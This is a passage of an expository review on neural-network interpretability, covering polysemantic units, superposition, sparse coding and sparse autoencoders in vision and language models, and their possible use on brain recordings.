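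Polysemantic units make connections hard to interpret. If two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives this as the reason early attempts to trace circuits made less progress in the later layers.

When a unit responds to more than one kind of image, the connections behind each response can sometimes be separated. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a unit that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders. For each kind of image, the researchers removed all but the connections needed for the unit's responses, and the two sets that remained were largely different. When they instead split the same images at random, the two sets were nearly identical, so the method itself did not produce the difference.

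Studying single units can also miss things that the network represents. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues examined CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. One of its units responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider", much like the medial temporal cell that responded to Halle Berry and her name. CLIP can often identify photographs of San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit.

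### The missing curve detectors

Cammarata and colleagues found orientations that none of the ten curve detectors covered. They thought that some other units, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, might help fill these gaps.

Gorton returned to the same layer with a sparse autoencoder, which looks for directions across many units instead of examining units one at a time. Some of its directions closely matched the known curve detectors, and others filled gaps in that set. The double-curve unit 3b:359 split into a detector for each curve and one for both. The double detector may be an error, because it shrank when Gorton made the autoencoder use fewer directions at a time. Gorton presented these results as examples and didn't claim to have tested the method systematically.

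*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, June 2026), which Cammarata coauthored, argues instead that the curve detectors all read from one continuous curve manifold. Its method groups directions into blocks, each of which switches on as a unit, so that a block can represent curves in general and the position within it can represent the particular orientation.

Suppose, as an idealized case, that a layer's activity for a curve of orientation θ lies at the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. Ten units with preferred orientations 36° apart will look like ten detectors. An autoencoder with room for 20 directions may find 20 detectors, and one with room for 40 may find 40, even though the network is the same. Some of the missing detectors may then be further slices of the same circle. The joint activity of broadly tuned units would represent a curve's orientation, much as it represents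 the direction of a reach in motor cortex.

The evidence for this account is still new. On artificial data built from known manifolds, the three versions of the block method recovered 93% to 97% of each manifold's variance, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. But Fel and colleagues generated the data from the same assumptions as their method, so the test favoured it. The hand-built circuit fits ten separate detectors and ten samples of one manifold equally well.

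### Random directions

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues questioned the focus on single units in the paper that introduced adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them. They collected the images that most excited a unit and the images that gave the highest value along a random direction in the space of unit activations. The images in each set seemed to have something in common, and the random directions looked as meaningful as the units. They concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole and that its axes, the individual units, have no special role.

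Their test relied on the highest-scoring images, which can make a random direction look more selective than it is. Suppose one unit responds only to dogs and another only to cars, each with a maximum of 10, and no image contains both. Along the direction 0.8 × dog + 0.6 × car, the best dog images score 8 and the best car images score 6, so the top of the list contains only dogs. Someone who looked only at those top images would call this direction a dog detector, even though it also responds to cars.

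Bau and colleagues tested the same claim with Network Dissection. They randomly rotated the axes of a layer of AlexNet, which keeps all the information. The number of different concepts that matched an axis fell by about 80%. For the networks and concepts they tested, this is good evidence that the units are easier to interpret than random directions. It doesn't show that the units are the most interpretable directions, and Gorton's results suggest that they often aren't.

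### Does removing a selective unit do more damage?

A unit that is easy to interpret may still be unimportant. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly each unit preferred one category of image:

$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's average response to its preferred category and μ_rest is its average over the others. A unit with averages of 8 and 2 scores 0.6. They then silenced units and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. Selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage. Removing a highly selective unit was generally no worse than removing one that responded to many categories.

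Later the same year Zhou, Bau and colleagues replied that overall accuracy hides damage to particular categories. If silencing a unit lowers accuracy on one of 1,000 equally common categories from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.03 percentage points. They found that removing a single unit often severely harmed accuracy on a few categories, and that selectivity did help predict this damage. In 2020 Bau and colleagues took a network that classified scenes and removed the 20 units, out of 512 in one layer, that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from about 81% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%, while its accuracy over all scenes fell by less than one percentage point.

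The two sets of results are compatible, since Morcos's group measured overall damage. However, networks don't seem to need much class selectivity. In 2020 Matthew Leavitt and Morcos penalized class selectivity during training and reduced it substantially with little or no loss of accuracy, and in one case with a gain. Their index also measures only selectivity for classes. A curve detector is very selective for curves but should score low on the index, because clocks, cups and wheels all contain curves.

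### Optimized images that mislead

Olah and colleagues consider feature visualization strong evidence about what a unit detects, since everything in the image is there only because it raised the unit's activity. In 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that this evidence can be misleading. They altered networks so that feature visualization produced whatever picture they had chosen, while the responses to photographs hardly changed. This works because optimized images look very unlike photographs, so an added circuit can recognise them and change what drives the unit.

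Nobody is known to have hidden such a circuit in InceptionV1. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that in ordinary networks, optimized images and photographs that excite the same unit produce quite different activity in many of the earlier layers. Photographs may therefore usually excite the unit in a different way from the optimized image. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the network, one can infer almost nothing from an optimized image about how the unit responds to other images. Cammarata and colleagues avoided much of this problem by also testing the curve detectors on photographs and drawings and examining their weights.

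Photographs seem to help people predict a unit's responses better than optimized images do. In 2021 Judy Borowski and colleagues showed volunteers either images optimized to activate a unit or photographs that strongly activated it, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. The volunteers were right 82% of the time after seeing optimized images and 92% after seeing photographs.

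Roland Zimmermann and colleagues used a similar test in 2023 to check whether larger networks have clearer units. They compared nine networks and found that units were no clearer in larger networks or in those trained on more data. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. A 2024 follow-up replaced the volunteers with an automatic measure and applied it to 835 networks. Those that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units. These results concern single units. Larger networks could still have clear features along other directions, and researchers have since mostly turned to looking for those.

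### Why the axes might matter

In a purely linear network, the choice of axes is arbitrary because rotating a layer's activity and reversing the rotation in the next set of weights leaves the output unchanged. ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. If two units have total inputs of 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the original pair by 45° first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The choice of axes therefore affects what the network computes, so training may favour some axes over others.

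In 2024 Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues asked whether different brains and networks favour the same axes. They matched each unit in one system with units in another that responded similarly to the same images or sounds, then repeated the comparison after randomly rotating one system's responses. The rotation lowered the match, which it would not have done if the axes were arbitrary. This was true between networks, between brains, and between networks and brains, in both vision and hearing. Measures that depend only on geometry, of the kind Kriegeskorte and Wei analysed, can't detect shared axes.

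The human data came from fMRI, which measures activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons, so a shared voxel axis need not be a shared neuron axis. Two systems can also share an axis that nobody can interpret.

### Comparing networks that mix features differently

Recent work on superposition seems to conflict with Khosla's result, because if networks pack many features into fewer units, two networks might represent the same features but mix them differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this lowers the match between units. If a unit in one network represents a single feature and its best match in the other mixes that feature equally with two independent ones, the correlation between the two units is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

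In one experiment, pairs of small networks were trained to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 units, starting from different random weights. The two networks in a pair usually mixed their shared features across units in different ways. Comparing directions found by sparse autoencoders, instead of units, made the two networks match much better when they had 16 or 32 units. With 8 units the match got worse, perhaps because the two networks had stored rather different features.

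Full-sized networks gave less uniform results. In pairs of convolutional ResNet50 networks, the autoencoders improved the match in a deep layer but reduced it in an intermediate one. In vision transformers, they improved it in both layers. The autoencoders also improved predictions of voxel responses in human visual cortex, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true features of these networks, so the autoencoders might be creating useful new representations instead of recovering existing ones.

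Superposition affects comparisons of geometry too, because compressing the features changes distances, which rotation does not. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out the effect for two systems that represent the same *n* features in *m* units each. If each system mixes the features at random, the expected similarity of their geometries is roughly

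$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

With 1,000 features in 100 units, the similarity score is about 0.09, even though the two systems represent the same features. If only a few features are active at a time, they can still be recovered from the units, so a low score need not mean that information is missing. In simulations, two systems that shared only some features could score higher than two with identical features, if the identical pair had compressed them more. A low similarity between a network and a brain area is therefore weak evidence that they represent different things.

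Liu and colleagues also tested real vision networks, including CLIP. In most comparisons, one network's autoencoder features predicted another network's activity better than the first network's units did. But they had given the autoencoders twice as many features as units and trained them jointly, partly to reconstruct each network's activity from the other's. A nonlinear method trained for that task would probably beat a linear prediction from the units whether or not the networks use superposition, so these results are weaker evidence than the simulations.

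These findings don't contradict Khosla's, because her group showed that units match better than randomly rotated ones, not that they match perfectly. Longon and colleagues suggest that different networks may even tend towards similar mixtures, whereas the formula *m*/(*m* + *n*) assumes that the mixtures are unrelated. Liu and colleagues cite some evidence against that assumption from visual neuroscience, where physiologists find V1 complex cells and face cells with much the same tuning in different individuals and species.

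## Features spread across neurons in language models

An experimenter can label a neuron in a language model like a unit in a vision network, by collecting the inputs that excite it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on Google's language model BERT and got a different label from each collection of text. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were questions about what a song means. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

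Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets contained the sentences with the strongest activations and which contained randomly chosen ones. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the randomly chosen sets. Random directions in activation space did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets. Across four collections of text, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

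Each collection covers only a small part of the range of sentences people could write, and BERT produces similar activity for similar sentences. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction in its activation space therefore tend to come from the same cluster and have something in common. Their shared topic may reflect the collection more than the neuron.

The "neurons" in this study were the 768 coordinates of the layer's output. There is less reason to expect those axes to be special because the output did not come directly from a step like ReLU. Units inside a layer might do better than random directions. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) also suggests that neurons that promote a particular next word should behave more consistently across collections.

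### Three features in two neurons

A network can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition and could explain why a single neuron seems to have several meanings. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with three features in two neurons. The features' directions are 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the activity of the two neurons is the sum of the directions of the features present. Multiplying each neuron's activity by a feature's coordinate for that neuron and adding the results gives a readout of that feature.

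| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout of 1 | Readout of 2 | Readout of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, its readout is 1 and the others are −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, which makes the result exactly right. When features 1 and 2 are both present, they interfere, and each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, they cancel, and the neurons' activity is the same as when no feature is present.

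In this code, neuron 1 responds most to feature 1 and falls below its baseline for features 2 and 3. Neuron 2 responds most to feature 2, falls below its baseline for feature 3 and doesn't respond to feature 1. Neither neuron responds most to feature 3, so an experimenter who listed preferred stimuli in a tuning study would probably conclude that the network doesn't represent it. But the two neurons' combined responses identify feature 3 as accurately as they identify features 1 and 2.

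How much interference matters depends on the decoder. In this example, subtracting the smallest of the three readouts from all of them and dividing by 1.5 recovers the features correctly when any one or two are present. With features 1 and 2 present, it turns (0.5, 0.5, −1) into (1, 1, 0). The method still fails when all three are present.

### When superposition pays

Superposition works best when few features are present at a time. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron whose activity rises with one feature and falls with another. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all of their variance, while the best linear decoder recovers only half.

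In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) studied a network that compresses many equally important features into *d* neurons. They proved that without a nonlinear step, overlapping the features does no better than giving *d* of them a neuron each and dropping the rest. They also proved that if the decoder cubes its readouts and the features are rare enough, the amount the network can recover grows as *d*³ instead of *d*.

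Mathematicians had studied the same problem under the name of compressed sensing, which concerns how few measurements are enough to reconstruct a sparse signal. If at most *K* of *N* features are present at once, the number of neurons *M* has to be roughly

$$M > K \ln\frac{N}{K}$$

up to a constant factor. With 20 of 3,200 features present, that comes to about 100 neurons. The guarantee assumes that the decoder knows every feature's direction and can search for the sparsest combination that fits. A single linear map that has to handle every combination needs far more neurons, nearly in proportion to *K*².

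Neurons can have several meanings without superposition, like the mixed pair in the prefrontal example. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure the difference. They estimated a network's features, took each feature's share *p*ᵢ of the total activity, and computed an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four equally active features give *F* = 4, which counts as twofold superposition if they share two neurons. In small networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks showed little or no superposition, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to inputs that aren't sparse. In ordinary networks, the method used to estimate the features limits the measure's accuracy.

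### From image patches to word meanings

The usual method for estimating features comes from a theory of V1. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why simple cells have the receptive fields they do. They described small patches of natural photographs as sums of elements from a learned dictionary, with as few elements active as possible. In its now common form, this method, called sparse coding, looks for the amounts *z* that minimize

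$$\lVert y-\Theta z\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

where *y* is the patch, each column of Θ is a dictionary element, and λ sets the price of activity. The method alternates between finding the best *z* for each patch and adjusting Θ. Starting from random elements, Olshausen and Field obtained small oriented patches of stripes much like the fields of simple cells, although nothing in the formula mentions edges.

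The units in this theory also compete. If a unit for a 10° bar already accounts for the image, a unit for 15° stays inactive even though the bar covers most of its field. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a thesis, describes a later version in which the units compete by inhibiting one another, as neurons might. A unit's response therefore depends on which other units exist as well as on its own dictionary element.

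*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces how researchers then applied the method to language. A computer can represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, estimated from the words that appear near it. Each number on its own is usually hard to interpret. In 2012 Brian Murphy and colleagues rewrote such lists as sparse sums of elements. To test the elements, they showed people groups like "one, two, three, elephant", in which all the words but one score highly on the same element. People picked out the odd word 92% of the time, compared with 46% when the groups were based on single numbers in the ordinary lists.

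Sparse coding can also separate the meanings of an ambiguous word. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite the example of "tie", whose vector is roughly a sum of several elements. The most important elements lie close to words about clothing and words about match results.

### The sparse autoencoder

A language model turns text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a fresh pattern of activity *x* at each one. Searching for the best *z* for billions of such patterns is too slow. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one fixed formula, its encoder, and uses a decoder to rebuild the pattern:

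$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts both parts to minimize the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

Researchers call each element of *z* a latent. A latent has a row of *W*enc, which determines what activates it, and a column of *W*dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. There are often 16 to 64 times as many latents as numbers in *x*. In the three-feature example, a successful autoencoder would have three latents with directions 120° apart.

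The penalty makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strength of every feature. If a feature is present with strength 1 and λ is 0.2, (1 − *z*)² + 0.2*z* is lowest at *z* = 0.9. Later versions avoid this bias, for instance by keeping only the *k* largest latents (TopK).

The fixed formula is a more serious limitation. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that an encoder that uses one can't recover everything a full search could. In the three-feature example, decoding two features at once required finding the smallest readout and subtracting it from the others, which a ReLU can't do because it acts on each latent separately.

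### Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their main dictionary had 4,096 latents, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. One latent responded mostly to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. The neuron that correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so checking the neurons one by one would not have found an Arabic unit.

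Removing the Arabic latent's contribution made the model less likely to predict Arabic text, and holding the latent at a high value made the model write in Arabic script. These results are stronger evidence than any list of examples, because they show that the rest of the model uses the latent's direction in the expected way.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues scaled this up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its normal maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

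Setting a latent to ten times its maximum takes the model well outside its normal range, so the experiment resembles electrical stimulation of MT more than the model's ordinary processing of text about San Francisco. The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

### Dictionaries that change with their size

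Bricken and colleagues had noticed that a latent for one subject could split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. If a network has a fixed list of features, a larger dictionary should mostly add the missing ones. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from large dictionaries into small ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the small dictionaries had lacked something. Others were useful only as replacements for latents already there.

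Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into elements that included scientists, Germany and famous people. They concluded that sparse autoencoders "do not find canonical units of analysis", because small dictionaries leave out some features and the elements of large ones can be divided further.

The penalty helps to explain this. Suppose a text is about a famous scientist, and the directions for fame and science are perpendicular and have length 1. Two separate latents, each with a strength of 1, add 2 to the sum that λ multiplies. A single latent for famous scientists points along the diagonal and adds only √2, or about 1.41. When the combination is common and the dictionary has room, the combined latent gives a lower penalty, whether or not the network represents famous scientists as a separate feature.

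Splitting can also leave gaps in what a latent detects. David Chanin and colleagues found latents that seemed to detect words beginning with a certain letter but did not activate on some of them. A latent for words starting with S might not activate on "short" because the latent for "short" already encodes its first letter. Someone who looked only at the strongest responses would label the latent "starts with S" and miss the exceptions.

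Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with different random starting weights. The runs shared only about 30% of their latents. Klindt and colleagues suggest that the imperfect encoder may cause these differences, in which case a better search might find the same features every time. Leask's results make this seem too optimistic, since the features found by a perfect search would still depend on the size of the dictionary and the penalty on activity.

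In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues published SAEBench, a standard set of tests, and ran it on more than 200 autoencoders. Autoencoders with better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably do better on the more practical tests, such as separating one concept from another. Other researchers found that linear classifiers fitted directly to a model's activity usually detected concepts at least as well as classifiers that used the autoencoders' latents.

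### Circles, squares and triangles

Some features may not be single directions. Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues found that several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Neighbouring days are about 51° apart, so moving two days forward means turning by about 103°. When the researchers moved a model's representation around the circle, its answers to questions about days changed accordingly. An ordinary autoencoder may give each day its own latent, but the dictionary then doesn't show that Sunday is next to Monday. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 raise the same problem.

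Adding directions also loses information about which features belong to the same object. In an example from Klindt and colleagues, the directions for blue, triangle, red and square have the same sum whether the scene contains a blue triangle and a red square or a blue square and a red triangle. A network that can tell the two scenes apart must represent more than that sum, perhaps with separate directions for combinations or for positions.

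### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual scores can distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. They first made artificial data from a known set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with each data point a sum of about 20 of them. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

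When every feature was equally common, three of the four dictionaries explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features; BatchTopK recovered only 3. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably true in language, TopK found 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Recovery was difficult because 100 dimensions is close to the limit given by the compressed-sensing formula, but TopK's success in the first test shows that it was possible. A user who saw only the explained variance could not have identified the correct dictionary.

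They then compared normal autoencoders with restricted ones on two language models, mainly Google's Gemma 2 2B. One restricted version had fixed, random decoder directions. Another had a random encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
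|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row is for JumpReLU autoencoders and the second for BatchTopK autoencoders. In a test of how well single latents match human concepts, the frozen and trained decoders both scored 0.70. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

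Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but this is mostly true of the soft-frozen one, which training could still change substantially. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, while a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any chosen target at right angles to that starting point. The fully frozen autoencoders did clearly worse at reconstruction and at changing facts. The results are good evidence that high scores don't prove a dictionary is good, but weaker evidence that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations and not the whole approach.

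### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries partly because they thought any one behaviour would involve too many neurons to follow. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the apparent need for so many neurons came partly from where earlier work had measured activity. Each transformer layer includes a block called an MLP, which computes the activity of many neurons with a nonlinear step and then mixes them into a shorter list of numbers. Earlier comparisons had used the mixed output, but Arora and colleagues used the neurons before mixing, where the nonlinear step gives the individual axes a special role.

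Their main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses "is" or "are" to agree with the subject of a sentence. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average activity. If *m* is the model's preference for the correct verb, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

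where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the preference is 4 for the whole model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving everything else alone, which should destroy the preference.

Circuits built from neurons before mixing were about 100 times smaller than those built from the mixed output. With a better method of estimating contributions, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, and dictionary latents no longer had an advantage. Neurons also avoid reconstruction error because they are part of the model itself.

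The second test repeated a well-known result from Anthropic. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had used a learned dictionary to trace these steps in a Claude model. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons in Llama, and 23 of them had clear descriptions and fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

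These experiments are a success for single units, and they use interventions instead of relying on tuning. But the neurons in a small circuit don't necessarily have one meaning each. The 200 neurons that matter for verbs may do different things in other sentences, and under superposition, many of them should. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Given the comparison, anyone proposing a new dictionary should first show that it does better than the neurons.

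### Tuning curves for latents

Researchers label a latent much as they label a neuron. Korznikov and colleagues describe a typical automatic method. One language model receives up to 15 passages that strongly activate the latent and writes a short description. A second model receives only that description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. Guessing would score 0.5, and fully trained latents averaged 0.90.

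This test is better than looking at top examples alone because the 50 active passages cover a range of strengths. Its weakness is that the other 50 are random. If a latent responds to deadlines and the description says "expressions of time", the second model will still get most passages right, since few random passages mention time. Near misses would be a harder test, as when Cammarata checked sharp angles against curves. The soft-frozen latents, at 0.88, did almost as well as the trained ones.

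The encoder is a linear-nonlinear model of the kind physiologists fit to V1 cells, so a latent can have all the problems of a neuron's tuning curve. Its label depends on which texts someone tested, as with BERT's neuron 221, and it may be inactive in cases that the label covers. It may also represent only one part of a circular feature. Shi, Li and colleagues add that the network does not necessarily use a feature that is easy to describe.

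Dictionaries still improve on single-neuron tuning. The latents are trained to reconstruct the whole pattern of activity together, so an experimenter can measure how much of it they fail to capture. The experimenter can also add or remove a latent's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the latent's label. This intervention test is more important than measuring reconstruction, but researchers have usually applied it to a few striking latents, not to millions.

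### Applying dictionaries to brain recordings

Klindt and colleagues propose using the same approach for brains. Their argument, which the same five authors also published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2026, has three steps. Theory suggests that networks trained to classify objects come to represent the underlying features of the world as weighted sums. Sparse coding can then separate those features, and researchers can test with people whether the results are interpretable.

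Klindt and colleagues tested the first step on a vision network, using pictures of a dog, a cat and both together. The activity for the joint picture was close to the sum of the activities for the separate ones, and further examples gave similar results. They acknowledge that the conditions of the theorem behind this step don't fit superposition very well. The theorem assumes that there are as many units as features and that every feature is present to some degree, while superposition involves fewer units than features and needs the features to be sparse.

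Responses in V1 also do not simply add, because normalization lets one pattern suppress a cell's response to another. A dictionary that only sums its elements would need an extra element for the combination or would misdescribe the suppression. One could try to undo the normalization first, but that requires a good model of it.

Recording a small sample of neurons can also create the appearance of superposition. If an area has a million neurons and represents 10,000 features in perpendicular directions, there is no superposition. But an experimenter who records 500 of those neurons sees 10,000 directions in 500 dimensions, where they have to overlap. A dictionary with more elements than recorded neurons might then fit very well, but this would reflect the sampling and wouldn't show that the brain uses superposition. Liu and colleagues tested their analysis of superposition on simulations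 and trained networks, which don't have this problem.

Brains are also noisy, and experimenters can collect much less data from them than from language models. Liu and colleagues' equations for superposition include no noise, but noise shared across neurons in a recording could easily take up dictionary elements of its own. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens. With one sample of neural activity every 20 milliseconds, collecting that many samples would take about 116 days of continuous recording, and successive samples would be far from independent.

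One way around the shortage is to train a large network on many recordings and apply the dictionary to the network. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder inside POYO+, a transformer that takes in calcium-imaging data and predicts variables such as an animal's pupil position and running speed. The latents come from the network's activity, not directly from the neurons'. A latent that follows running speed could correspond to a pattern in the cortex, or the network may have constructed it because it was trained to predict speed. Removing the latent would show whether POYO+'s predictions depend on it, but testing whether the animal relies on a matching pattern in the cortex would require an experiment on the corresponding neurons.
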